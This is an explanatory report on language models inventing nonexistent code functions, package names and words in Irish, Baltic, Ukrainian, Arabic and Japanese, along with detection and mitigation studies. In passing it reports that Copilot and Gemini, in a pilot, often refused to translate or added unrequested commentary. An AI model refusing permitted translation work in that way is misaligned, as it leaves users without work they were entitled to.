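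Parameters were harder for the models. When they had to write out a function's complete list of parameters from memory, 6% to 14% of their answers generally belonged to a different version, and 7% to 42% had never appeared in any version, depending on the library and the model. Some of the answers that had never appeared may be valid, since a Python function can accept parameters that its definition does not list. The test is also harsher than ordinary coding, where a model can leave out any optional parameter it is unsure of. Telling the models which version to use did not improve their choice of function. They had no tools and no chance to reason before answering. In a smaller test on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores but did not eliminate the difference between functions that had changed and functions that had not.

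A model can also attach a real name to the wrong function. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give this example from pandas, a library for working with tables:

`pd.DataFrame(df, columns=df.columns, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))`

In pandas, `merge`, which joins two tables, has a `suffixes` parameter, but `DataFrame`, which creates a table, does not. Similarly, NumPy arrays have an `astype` method, which converts their numbers to another type, but PyTorch tensors do not, so `x.astype('float32')` fails if `x` is a tensor.

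A model can also use a function name from the wrong programming language. `items.push(3)` adds an item to a list in JavaScript, but Python uses `items.append(3)`, so calling `push` on a Python list is an error that a JavaScript programmer would understand. None of these studies counts how many invented functions come from other libraries or languages.

### Private code

A company's private code is normally absent from a model's training text, so the model has to find the function names in the prompt or guess them. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot study on an internal project at Huawei. The study used 200 code snippets, half calling functions from outside libraries and half calling functions defined in the project itself. It tested four models from 2023: CodeLlama 7B and 13B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and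 6.7B. Their average error rate was 12.75% on calls to outside libraries and 85.25% on calls to the project's own functions.

Both rates include misuse of real functions as well as invented names. The sample and the models are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Even with valid functions in the prompt, the models got 44% of the project's calls wrong.

In one public Java project, code calls the method `willReact()` on an object named `reaction` to check whether a character will react. CodeLlama 7B wrote `getReact()` instead, building it from the tokens `get`, `Re`, `act` and a final token with the brackets. The guess was sensible because the same class has a method `setReact`, and Java programmers usually pair a `set` method with a `get` method of the same name. The project's developers did not follow that convention.

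Newer models have similar trouble in unfamiliar projects. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had three models, including Qwen3-Coder, write changes to open-source projects. The changes often failed to compile, frequently because they used undeclared functions, variables and data fields.

### Finding invented names without running the code

A static checker examines code without running it. To detect an invented function, it must first work out which library or object the function is supposed to belong to. For `tf.Session()`, it reads the import line, finds that `tf` stands for TensorFlow and searches the names in the installed version. `Session` is not among them, so the checker reports an error. When a function is called on an object, the checker must also infer the object's type. If the code contains `table = pd.DataFrame(data)`, it infers that `table` is a DataFrame and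 checks every later `table.something` against the contents of that type.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two standard checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on code from Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. The tasks came from three benchmarks, DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench, which require Python code that uses libraries and run that code against tests. According to the paper's abstract, the models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses.

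That range probably overstates the problem. The paper's 8.1% is a share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000, not of all its responses. The paper gives rates as a share of all responses only for the three small models, from 5.4% to 22.2%. On BigCodeBench, 20.4% of GPT-4's answers failed to run and 36.6% of its errors were imaginary features, which suggests a rate of roughly 7%. The category also includes errors that involve no invention, such as values of the wrong type and packages missing from the test computer. One of the paper's examples, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package on PyPI.

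Pyright, generally the better of the two checkers, flagged between 14% and 85% of the imaginary features. The lowest figure was for GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench, which covers 139 libraries, and the highest was for Claude 3 on DS-1000, which covers seven. Many flags were right by accident, because the checker had complained about something else in the same code. The researchers examined 200 failures from each benchmark by hand:

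| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of the most that such tools could ever catch. It stays well below 100% because some failures depend on things outside the code. For instance, a calculation may fail only when a column of data mixes numbers with text, or the prompt may not say what type of input the code will receive. Other failures come from faults in the benchmark's own tests.

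Few of these failures involve invented names, so the ceiling does not limit how many invented functions a checker could find. A checker with a complete list of NumPy's contents can easily catch a call like `np.linear_regression`. But Python does make some invented methods harder to catch. Selecting one column of a pandas table can produce a different type of object from selecting two, and the two types have different methods. A checker that loses track of the type cannot determine which methods exist.

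Checks work better on a narrower task. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a tool that checks code against Android's actual API. Qwen2.5 and Codestral were each used to update 51 pieces of code that contained old Android functions. Qwen2.5 failed on 32, and 26 of those failures contained hallucinations. Codestral failed on 36, with hallucinations in 21. The tool raised no false alarms.

### Blocking invented names as the model writes

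Constrained decoding prevents some inventions instead of detecting them afterwards. Each time the model generates a token, the software blocks every option that could not lead to an allowed output. Chen and colleagues take the allowed names from the project itself, using static analysis to find the methods available at the point where the model is writing. The software splits each name into tokens and arranges the tokens in a tree, where names with the same beginning share a branch. As the model writes a name, the software follows the tree and blocks any token that does not continue an allowed name.

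In the Java example, the allowed methods include `getCurrentActivity`, `setCurrentActivity`, `setReact` and `willReact`. If the model begins with `get`, it can no longer write `getReact` and can only complete `getCurrentActivity`, which exists but does the wrong job. Blocking can therefore replace an invented name with a misused real one. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by also listing the valid names in the prompt. On 416 examples from recent Java projects, their combined method cut the share of wrong calls by 74% on average, compared with adding similar code from the project to the prompt.

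Miranda-Pena and colleagues had less success when they applied constraints to whole Python programs. They took the allowed names from library documentation and tested the three small models on all three benchmarks. The rate of imaginary features fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in three. The share of correct answers also fell in six. Granite 3B had the largest relative improvement on DS-1000, where its rate fell from 10.4% to 6.7%, but its share of correct answers fell from 8.9% to 6.5%. The constraints increased the average response time from 22 to 35 seconds.

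The software's main weakness was that it checked only names directly after the name of a library. For instance, it missed `punctuation_pattern`, an invented parameter of scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`, because the code had imported `CountVectorizer` separately and did not repeat the library's name. It also rejected valid code such as `tf.int32` where the documentation was incomplete.

Blocking invalid parameters did not guarantee a correct program. When asked for a horizontal stem plot (a chart of points on thin lines), one model used the parameter `use_line_collection`, which only older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted. When restricted to valid parameters, the model still produced a plot that did not meet the request.

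### Requests that name something nonexistent

In these experiments the models supplied the wrong names, but in *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested what happens when the user supplies one. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for mathematical impossibilities, and others named packages, functions or language features that do not exist. One request was to add the Rust crate `serde_ultra` and use it to convert data to JSON, a common text format. They gave the requests to 17 open models of 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 94% of a sample of 138.

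| Nonexistent item in the request | Accepted, all 17 models | Accepted, five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header (a file that lists a library's functions) | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, treated the nonexistent npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` as real and wrote installation instructions, examples and a list of options for it. Dasu and colleagues do not establish why models did so much better on Java APIs. One possible reason is that Java's standard library is fixed and well documented, whereas anyone can add a package to npm, so an unfamiliar npm name is not in itself suspicious.

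These percentages measure how often models accept a false name from a user, so they are not comparable to Churilov's rates, which measure how often models invent names unprompted. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates in the test, but only 4.80% of the packages it named in response to Churilov's ordinary requests did not exist.

The acceptance rate also depends on which names the researchers chose and how they worded the requests. The npm figure comes from only 12 requests. Across all the impossible requests, the models accepted 64% of those that asked for an example for internal documentation, but only 43% of those from somebody learning the language. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, the models accepted the mistake only 14% of the time. Responses that expressed doubt but still supplied the code counted as acceptance.

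Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy, which come closer to measuring unprompted invention. About 5% of the 1,547 responses were hallucinations. Roughly three-quarters of those, or about 3% of all responses, used something that does not exist. In one such response, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate on the impossible requests, used two methods that Java's standard library lacks, `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`, though neither appeared in the request.

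### Do models invent syntax?

If syntax corresponds to grammar, models should seldom invent it in a language that is common in their training data. There seems to be no direct count of invented keywords or rules, partly because researchers have categorized errors in other ways. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 3,120 code samples by type of hallucination but excluded simple syntax errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 programs that had crashed or failed to compile, but dropped the general category of syntax errors because it overlapped with other categories.

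Most syntax errors are ordinary slips, such as a missing bracket, rather than invented syntax, such as `x++` in Python, so counts of syntax errors give only an upper limit on invented syntax. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports that syntax errors typically make up less than 10% of failures in languages with a reasonable amount of training text. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found up to 15.6% in code from Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the highest counts arose because the models mixed English explanations into the code. The examples in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* include missing brackets and a `case` statement outside its `switch` block, both misuses of real syntax.

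Models also confuse whole programming languages. *Evaluating Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Kabore and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on requests for code in 13 languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo used the requested language 91% of the time, but CodeLlama 34B only 46%. When models used the wrong language, it was most often Python. For example, when asked for a function in Kotlin, CodeLlama began with `def find_parity(x):`, which is Python.

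Programs written in the wrong language also mostly use real syntax. CodeLlama's were valid in the language it had used 93% of the time, compared with 85% for its programs in the right language. Moumoula and colleagues describe the switch as "strategic", as if the models chose the language in which they make fewer mistakes. A simpler explanation is that Python is so common in training text that its tokens are often the most probable.

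When the models translated existing programs, they used the wrong language only about 1% to 3% of the time, but those translations were more often invalid. 56% of CodeLlama's wrong-language translations were valid, compared with 77% of the others. Some of the invalid ones may have mixed the rules of two languages, which would count as invented syntax, but the researchers did not report how many.

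Models write much worse code in Gleam and MoonBit, two recent programming languages with little public code to train on. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* reports that GPT-4o solved 91% of the HumanEval problems in Python, 60% in Racket (an older but uncommon language), 13% in MoonBit and 8% in Gleam. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 97% in Python to 7% in MoonBit and 5% in Gleam. Syntax errors were also far more common in the two new languages than in Java, so models follow a language's rules less reliably when they have seen very little of it.

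### Newer models and agents that run their code

No one seems to have measured yet how often the strongest agents of late 2026 invent functions in ordinary work, so the evidence is indirect. On short, self-contained problems, the mistake was already rare in some models from 2025. Nogueira and colleagues used 1,651 contest-style programming problems, which rarely need more than a language's standard library. Qwen2.5 14B produced 2,486 C++ programs that failed to compile, with errors that included 199 undeclared functions and 86 nonexistent fields or methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B produced only 102 such programs, with 3 undeclared functions and 8 nonexistent fields or methods. Even these errors may not all be inventions, since a model may call a function it has yet to write and then leave it out.

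An agent that runs its code can also try again after calling an invented function, because the error usually includes the function's name. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by command-line agents had recovered from at least one error, although that figure covers errors of every kind.

When Nogueira and colleagues gave the models error feedback on programs with an undeclared function, the new version passed every test in only 7.9% of cases. In some of the other cases, the models may have removed the undeclared function but failed a test for another reason.

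Running the code also misses some mistakes. An invented function can go unnoticed in a part of the program that the tests never reach. A real but unsuitable function may cause no error at all. Cipollone and colleagues argue that what a model has learned about a library therefore matters even in an agent, because without a sign of a problem, nothing prompts the model to open the documentation.

Agents can also make mistakes in tool calls, which are instructions from the model to the surrounding software, for instance to open a file or run a program. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for hallucinated tool calls. Its detector checks each call against the actual state of the computer before running it and sends the model a correction if the two do not match. This feedback fixed 95% of the invalid calls and shortened the tasks by 15.8%.

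## Invented Irish words in machine translation

Irish has regular rules for building words, but models are trained on far less Irish than English. A model may therefore be able to build a word without having learned whether anyone uses it, much as it may guess the name of a function in a library that rarely appeared in its training data. In a study presented in June 2025, Castilho and colleagues had two models translate technical English into Irish and examined the nonexistent words in the translations. One of their 73 examples is *shraitheamar*, an invented verb for "we sequenced".

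### Texts chosen to produce errors

In a pilot test, general news articles produced no invented words, but scientific and medical texts did. For the main study, Castilho and colleagues therefore chose three texts full of technical terms: a news article on wind turbines, another on Arm processors (the chips in most phones) and a TED Talk on synthetic life. Together they have 225 sentences.

The pilot also included Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Both added commentary and often refused to translate, so the main study used only two models, both from OpenAI. The larger was GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which the paper calls "GPT4". The smaller was GPT-4o Mini, which ChatGPT switched users to after 50 messages in three hours.

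The researchers gave the models whole texts, but split the TED Talk into three parts for Mini, which tended to stop before the end. They told the models to translate every word except names and add no comments. They then picked out the nouns and verbs that do not exist in Irish. The translations also contained invented adverbs and a few invented adjectives, which the researchers left out for lack of space and time.

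### How many words the models invented

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented verbs | 6 | 4 |
| Invented nouns | 15 | 48 |
| All invented words | 21 | 52 |
| Verbs that follow Irish rules | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Nouns that follow Irish rules | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 19 of 48 (39.6%) |
| Published rate per 1,000 tokens | 0.86 | 2.14 |

Nouns account for 63 of the 73 inventions. Castilho and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of Irish nouns, which follow five patterns of endings. A simpler reason may be that most technical terms are nouns. A larger share of Mini's inventions than of GPT-4o's broke the rules, but Mini invented so many more words that it also produced more that looked like proper Irish (21, against GPT-4o's 15).

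The table counts each distinct form once, however often it appears. Mini wrote *gaothchumhachta*, an invented word for "turbine", nine times and its plural *gaothchumhachtaí* six times, and these 15 uses count as two. Invented words therefore appear in the translations more often than the totals show.

Another reason the published rates are almost certainly too low is that they appear to use an inflated token count. They assume about 24,000 tokens in the 225 English sentences, with an average of 142 per sentence in the article on Arm processors. The texts come from an existing collection described in *DELA Corpus* (Castilho, Cavalheiro Camargo and colleagues, 2021), which lists a science talk of 130 sentences at 2,485 tokens. The Irish study gives 13,605 tokens for its own talk of 130 sentences. The larger figure looks like a count of characters. If so, the three texts have roughly 4,400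 words, and the rates are about 5 invented words per 1,000 for GPT-4o and 12 for Mini.

The contrast between general news and technical text resembles one that Jain and colleagues found in code, where GPT-4o did far better with common functions than with rare ones. The Irish evidence is much weaker, because Castilho and colleagues do not say how much news text the pilot included. They also conclude that general texts led to "fewer" invented words, not none.

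### Four invented words

A few rules of Irish explain how the models built these words. Verbs take endings that show tense and sometimes person. Most endings have two spellings, depending on whether the root's last vowel is broad (*a*, *o* or *u*) or slender (*e* or *i*), so in the present tense *mol* ("praise") becomes *molann* and *bris* ("break") becomes *briseann*. The past tense also adds an *h* to soften the first consonant, as in *bhriseamar* ("we broke"). The same softening usually affects the second part of a compound word.

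*Shraitheamar* has the same structure as *bhriseamar*, except that its root, *sraith*, is a noun. English freely uses nouns as verbs, and "sequence" is both, so GPT-4o may have applied the English pattern to Irish. Both models also made a verb from the noun *cód* ("code"). For the verb in "triplets of those letters code for", Mini wrote *códann* and GPT-4o wrote *códálann*, with an extra syllable that occurs in real verbs such as *tástálann* ("tests").

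GPT-4o translated "tends" as *tendeann* in a sentence about devices with an Arm processor. The invented word is the English verb *tend* with the correct Irish present-tense ending. Irish expresses "tend to" with a phrase rather than a single verb. The mistake resembles calling JavaScript's `push` on a Python list, because the model took a real word from English, which made up more of its training data, and put it in the right grammatical position in Irish.

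Mini translated "windmill" as *gaothmhoill*, which joins *gaoth* ("wind") to *moill* ("delay") and correctly softens the *m*. The model probably chose *moill* because it looks and sounds like the English "mill". The usual Irish term is *muileann gaoithe*, literally "mill of wind". In several of Mini's compounds, only the first half suits the English word. For "benchmarks", it joined *comhair* ("co-operation") to *líon* ("full number"), and neither half fits.

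***Micririaltóir***, GPT-4o's word for "microcontroller", is the most successful of the four. It combines *micri-* ("micro") with *rialtóir* ("controller"), and needs no added *h* because *r* never takes one. The New English-Irish Dictionary translates "microcomputer" as *micriríomhaire*, which adds the same prefix to *ríomhaire* ("computer"). But *rialtóir* means a person who controls something, and Castilho and colleagues point out that a controller in a machine would be a *rialtán*.

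### Replacing Irish words and filling gaps

*Micririaltóir* is one of only three inventions for which Castilho and colleagues say that Irish had no official term. The other two are *fótamhicreagraf* ("photomicrograph") and *Seanríochtaí*, literally "old kingdoms", for Archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. All three came from GPT-4o. Much more often, the models invented a word where Irish already had one:

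| English | Invented word | Model | Existing Irish word |
|---|---|---|---|
| triplets | *tripléid* | GPT-4o | *tríríní* |
| genomics | *géanómóireacht* | GPT-4o | *géanómaíocht* |
| blades | *blaide* | Mini | *lanna* |
| cassettes | *cásáidí* | Mini | *caiséid* |
| alchemy | *alcaimíocht* | Mini | *ailceimice* |

Castilho and colleagues call this "Lazy Gaelicisation" because the model respelled the sound of the English word in an Irish way. CodeGemma made a similar mistake when it built a function name from the wording of the task instead of using the library's own name. An Irish reader who knows English could usually guess what the respelled words mean, so they hinder understanding less than *gaothmhoill* but are also easier to accept as real.

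Irish speakers adapt English words in the same way, and some of the results become standard. A 1959 English-Irish dictionary translated "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe* ("garden of animals"), but a 1977 dictionary had *zú* instead. A linguist checking a translation against the 1959 dictionary would have had to class *zú* as Lazy Gaelicisation. *Zú* differs from *blaide* in that people adopted it.

New official terms cause the opposite problem. Castilho and colleagues suggest that *naoisil*, the correct word for "nacelle" (the housing behind a turbine's blades), may be newer than GPT-4o's training text, since the national terminology database constantly adds words. In 2018, for example, it published *ceárta chomhspéise* for "hackspace". A model cannot have learned a term coined after its training text was collected, just as it cannot have learned a function added to a library later.

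### Problems with the count

GPT-4o translated "nacelle" as *nascáil*. Castilho and colleagues count this as an invented word although they translate it as "linkage", which suggests that it is a real word with the wrong meaning. Some other inventions are closer to misspellings, such as *cilivata*, which is two letters away from *cileavata*, the correct word for "kilowatt". The totals therefore mix invented words with misspelled or misused real ones, as do the totals in many of the code studies.

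The decisions about which words follow Irish rules are even less reliable. Castilho and colleagues reject *simuláid* ("simulation") because *simul* is not an acceptable Irish root, but they accept *simulaíonn* ("simulates") and *simulachtóir* ("simulator"), which have the same root. They reject *evólúisian* ("evolution") partly because the Irish alphabet lacks the letter *v*, which also appears in *cileavata*. They do not say how they checked the words or whether different people judged them alike. Another team might well get percentages other than 73.3% and 39.6%, although the large difference between the models' totals would probably remain.

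The study also cannot show how often people see invented words in ordinary use, because the researchers picked texts that they expected to cause the error and asked again when a model left a word in English. They used two models from one company, and the sample is so small that GPT-4o's figure for verbs depends on six words. These limits do not undermine the study's main purpose of finding out how the invented words are built, but they make its rates a poor basis for comparison with those for package names.

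*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translation between artificial languages with fixed vocabularies. Because the vocabularies are fixed, software can detect an invented word by checking whether it belongs to either language, without relying on a dictionary. This check is as reliable as a lookup for a missing package in code. Models sometimes produced words that belonged to neither language.

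### Lithuanian and Latvian

A hand count of nonexistent words in two other small European languages is in some ways a better guide to ordinary use. For *Localizing AI*, Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025) asked models ten general questions, such as when the Soviet Union collapsed and what artificial intelligence is. Native-speaker linguists marked every word in the answers that does not exist in the language.

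| Model | Invented words per 1,000, Lithuanian | Invented words per 1,000, Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (apparently the 8B version) | 42.8 | 38.7 |

These models were writing their own answers rather than translating, so no English source text pushed them towards a particular word. The questions were not especially technical, so invented words can appear in everyday prose, at least in these languages, despite what the Irish pilot found with news articles. GPT-4o's rates are close to the corrected Irish estimate of about 5 per 1,000, but this may be partly coincidence, because the Irish study counted only nouns and verbs, and counted each form once.

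The samples are again very small. GPT-4o wrote only 320 words of Lithuanian, so its rate of 3.1 represents a single invented word. The researchers also ran compressed versions of the open models. In their other tests, compression made Llama noticeably worse but hardly affected Gemma. According to their abstract, all the open multilingual models make errors in at least 1 in 20 words, but that figure includes faulty grammar, and Gemma 2 made errors in only about 1 in 25 words of Lithuanian.

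Two versions of Llama 2 that another group had trained further on Lithuanian produced no invented words in more than 2,000 words of output. This suggests that training on more text in the language greatly reduces invented words, even in an older and smaller model. However, the two versions answered only five and four of the ten questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered nine.

### Tests of newer models

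No one seems to have published a similar count for translation into Irish, Welsh, Scottish Gaelic or Icelandic by a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on grammar and overall translation quality, but these tests give only indirect evidence of how often the models invent words.

*GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on Scottish Gaelic, a close relative of Irish, with 120 multiple-choice questions on grammar and idiom. With instructions in Gaelic, the two models from the Irish study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got 50.0% and 34.2% right, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3%, above the average of 78.1% for 30 fluent speakers. If their Irish was about as good as their Gaelic, the two models in the Irish study were weak by the standards of early 2026.

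The comparison with people needs some care because the test seems to reward the grammar taught in courses. The 12 native speakers averaged 70.9%, while seven advanced speakers, most of whom had started learning as adults, averaged 82.6%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the fluent speakers on everyday material such as short questions and set phrases.

Choosing the right form from a list is also easier than producing it. The wrong answers in the test were, as far as possible, forms that people use, so a model had little chance to accept an invented word and no chance to write one. Devine and colleagues also had the models translate into Gaelic, but they scored the results by how many words and character sequences matched a professional translation. Invented words and valid synonyms both lower such a score, so it doesn't show how often the models invented words.

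*Irish-BLiMP* (2025) asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect Irish sentence in 1,020 pairs. GPT-5, the best model tested, chose correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 90.1% for fluent speakers. *Ní thuigim*, an article the test's designers wrote for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reports that the models had the most trouble with verbs and negation. One pair tested whether a past-tense verb takes the softening *h*, the kind of rule GPT-4o got right in *shraitheamar*.

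Newer or larger models are not always better at small languages. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on the Gaelic questions, below both GPT-5 (69.2%) and the much older GPT-4o. Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking regions, launched a public ranking of models on Irish in June 2026 and reported that Claude 3.7 seemed worse than Claude 3.5 on many tasks. Later that month, the agency ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 sixth (*Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026).

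Some tests for small languages are themselves poor. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined 12 tests that developers use for Icelandic. They found errors in all 250 questions they sampled from one machine-translated test. Another test, supposedly translated by humans, rendered the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. A high score on such questions does not show that a model writes real Icelandic.

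More capable models do not always invent fewer words. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) had models write Greek verse while software checked the rhymes. GPT-4o invented few words, while Claude 4.5 invented many, most of them plausible, including *tharrama*, which seems to blend the words for "courage" and "dawn". According to the paper, the strict rhyme check pushes capable models to make up a word when no existing one fits.

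### Enriching or eroding Irish

Castilho and colleagues ask whether words like these would enrich Irish or erode it, and deliberately leave the question open. Technical fields often lack Irish terms, and a word such as *micririaltóir* could fill a gap. Some people also see imperfect Irish as a step towards fluency. But linguists have criticised English-based words that displace existing Irish ones. Very few of the 73 words support the case for enrichment, because most of the models' inventions had no gap to fill.

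The invented words also resemble the mistakes of people learning Irish, who add Irish endings to English words. Castilho and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply rules of word formation much as learners do, although similar mistakes can have different causes. The resemblance matters because many users of Irish are learners, who are less likely than native speakers to notice that a word is not real. *Irish-BLiMP* warns that faulty machine-written text could lower the quality of the Irish that people learn and use.

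Invented words could also reach later models. In *Qomhrá*, McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate a large set of English training examples into Irish, then trained an Irish-English model on the translations. The new model would have learned any word that Gemini invented and nobody removed. Because so little genuine Irish text is available, a few thousand machine-made sentences affect a model more than they would in English.

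No one knows how much of this is happening. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *AI na Gaeilge Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026) found that public services in Ireland still made little use of Irish in their AI systems, which limits one way invented words could spread. No one seems to have traced an invented Irish word from a model's output into other people's writing, as Eriksen traced `react-codeshift` into public code.

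## Nonexistent words in Ukrainian and Arabic, and impossible characters in East Asian scripts

Irish uses the Latin alphabet, so a model can spell Irish words with tokens that it also uses for English. Ukrainian, Arabic and Japanese share few tokens with English, and older models had few tokens for them. In 2024, researchers attributed some of the nonexistent words that models write in these languages to this shortage, along with Japanese words containing characters that no Japanese writer would use. But models also had less training text in these languages than in English, which could cause many of the same errors.

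### Languages with few tokens of their own

Because tokens come from the most frequent strings in a sample of text, a mostly English sample produces mostly English tokens. Mistral 7B, an open model first released in 2023, has 32,768 tokens. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (Kiulian, Polishko and colleagues, 2024) found that only 70 of these were for Arabic and 29 for Georgian, too few to cover the Georgian alphabet. The model averaged 3.35 tokens per Ukrainian word and 7.61 per Georgian word.

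A model cannot misspell a word that it writes as a single token, but an eight-token word takes eight choices, and a wrong one at any point can produce a nonexistent word. If the chance of a wrong choice were 1% at every token, about 3% of three-token words and 8% of eight-token words would contain one. In real models, the last tokens of a long word are often nearly certain once the first have been chosen, so splitting words into smaller tokens does not necessarily cause more errors.

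Kiulian and colleagues also suggest that tokens of one or two letters make grammar harder to learn, because each carries little meaning by itself and the model has to rely more on the surrounding text.

### A count of nonexistent words

Kiulian and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B in both Ukrainian and Arabic to separate the effect of tokens from the effect of training text. The first was the original model, and the second was trained further on Wikipedia articles in English and the target language, about 2 billion tokens in all. They trained the third on the same articles, but first replaced most of the model's non-English tokens with new ones for the target language. This reduced the average Ukrainian word from 3.35 tokens to 2.55.

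They gave each version the first three words of 500 texts and let it continue for up to 128 tokens. Software then looked up every word in a large list and calculated what they call the non-existing words ratio:

non-existing words ratio = generated words absent from the list ÷ all generated words

The Ukrainian list had 2.6 million distinct words from a collection of fiction, and the Arabic list had 3.9 million from historical, modern and dialect sources. Native speakers also read the continuations and gave each one a grammar score of 1 if they found no fault and 0 if they found any. The score covered more than grammar, since a typing error, an invented word or a wrong capital letter was enough for a zero.

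| Version of Mistral 7B | Nonexistent words, Ukrainian | Nonexistent words, Arabic | Faultless texts, Ukrainian | Faultless texts, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 86.3% | 26.4% | 4.0% |
| Further training | 3.2% | 7.9% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| Further training and new tokens | 3.0% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 54.8% |

Further training produced most of the fall in nonexistent words. The new tokens barely changed that rate in Ukrainian and changed it modestly in Arabic. They improved grammar much more, raising the share of error-free texts by 11.5 percentage points in Ukrainian and more than doubling it in Arabic. The true benefit may be even larger, because the new tokens are longer and 128 of them hold more words. The third version therefore probably wrote longer passages, which gave it more chances to make errors.

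As the model's Ukrainian improved, its English got worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the version with new tokens scored 25%, no better than guessing, down from 59% for the original. Gentler training kept the English score at about 51% but lowered the share of faultless Ukrainian texts to 42%. The rate of nonexistent Ukrainian words was about 3% with both kinds of training.

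### How many of the missing words were inventions

The 86.3% for Arabic does not measure how often the original model invented words, because the model often switched to English. About 60% of the tokens it produced after an Arabic prompt were English, as were about 35% after a Ukrainian prompt. English words are normally absent from an Arabic word list, so they could count as nonexistent.

Kiulian and colleagues measured language switching separately, as the share of words that contained foreign letters without a good reason. In the original model's output, this share was 51.5% for Ukrainian and 45% for Arabic. Only 8.9% of the Ukrainian words counted as nonexistent, so most of the switched words must have counted as real. This may be because the word list, which the paper describes as "mostly Ukrainian", also contained English words.

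In Arabic, about 41% of the words would still be unexplained even if every switched word had counted as nonexistent. The original model therefore probably wrote a lot of Arabic-looking text that was not Arabic, though these figures don't show how much.

A word list also misses real words. A list taken from fiction will lack many names and technical terms, and Arabic attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the next word, which multiplies the forms a list would need. This problem is limited, because only 3.0% of the Ukrainian words and 5.0% of the Arabic words from the best versions of the trained models were missing from the lists. The lists therefore cannot have lacked much more than that of the ordinary vocabulary these models used. But gaps in the lists and texts cut off mid-word at the 128-token limit could each account for a large part of those last few percent, so the difference between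 3.2% and 3.0% in Ukrainian means very little.

### Two Japanese words that merge

Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. In UTF-8, the usual system, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and most Chinese characters three. Japanese uses thousands of Chinese characters, and many models have tokens for only some of them, so they have to write the rest in pieces.

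*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that tokenizers use bytes. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 build their tokens directly from bytes, so a token can end in the middle of a character. Llama 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use tokens made of whole characters, but add a token for each byte to spell characters that aren't in the vocabulary. With either method, a model can write the first bytes of one character and then add bytes that turn it into a different one.

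In *LLM Neologism*, Iwamoto and Kanayama (2024) explain the error with two common Japanese words that begin with the same character and appear in similar contexts. The bytes below are in hexadecimal, with two digits or letters for each byte.

| String | Meaning | Bytes of the first character | Bytes of the second character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 保険 | insurance | E4 BF 9D | E9 99 BA |
| 保証 | guarantee | E4 BF 9D | E8 A8 BC |
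| 保陼 | none | E4 BF 9D | E9 99 BC |

Suppose the model is about to write "insurance":

1. It writes 保 as one token, which fits both words.
2. It writes a token containing E9 99, the first two bytes of 険. Only BA can now complete the intended word.
3. It computes a probability for every possible next token. BC is also likely in this context because it ends "guarantee", and nothing rules it out. If BC gets the higher probability, the model will usually write it.
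4. The software joins E9 99 and BC and displays 陼, a character that hardly anyone uses in Japanese.

Another of their examples, 勤勠, is formed the same way. Its second character combines the first two bytes of 務, from 勤務 ("work"), with the last byte of 怠, from 勤怠 ("work attendance").

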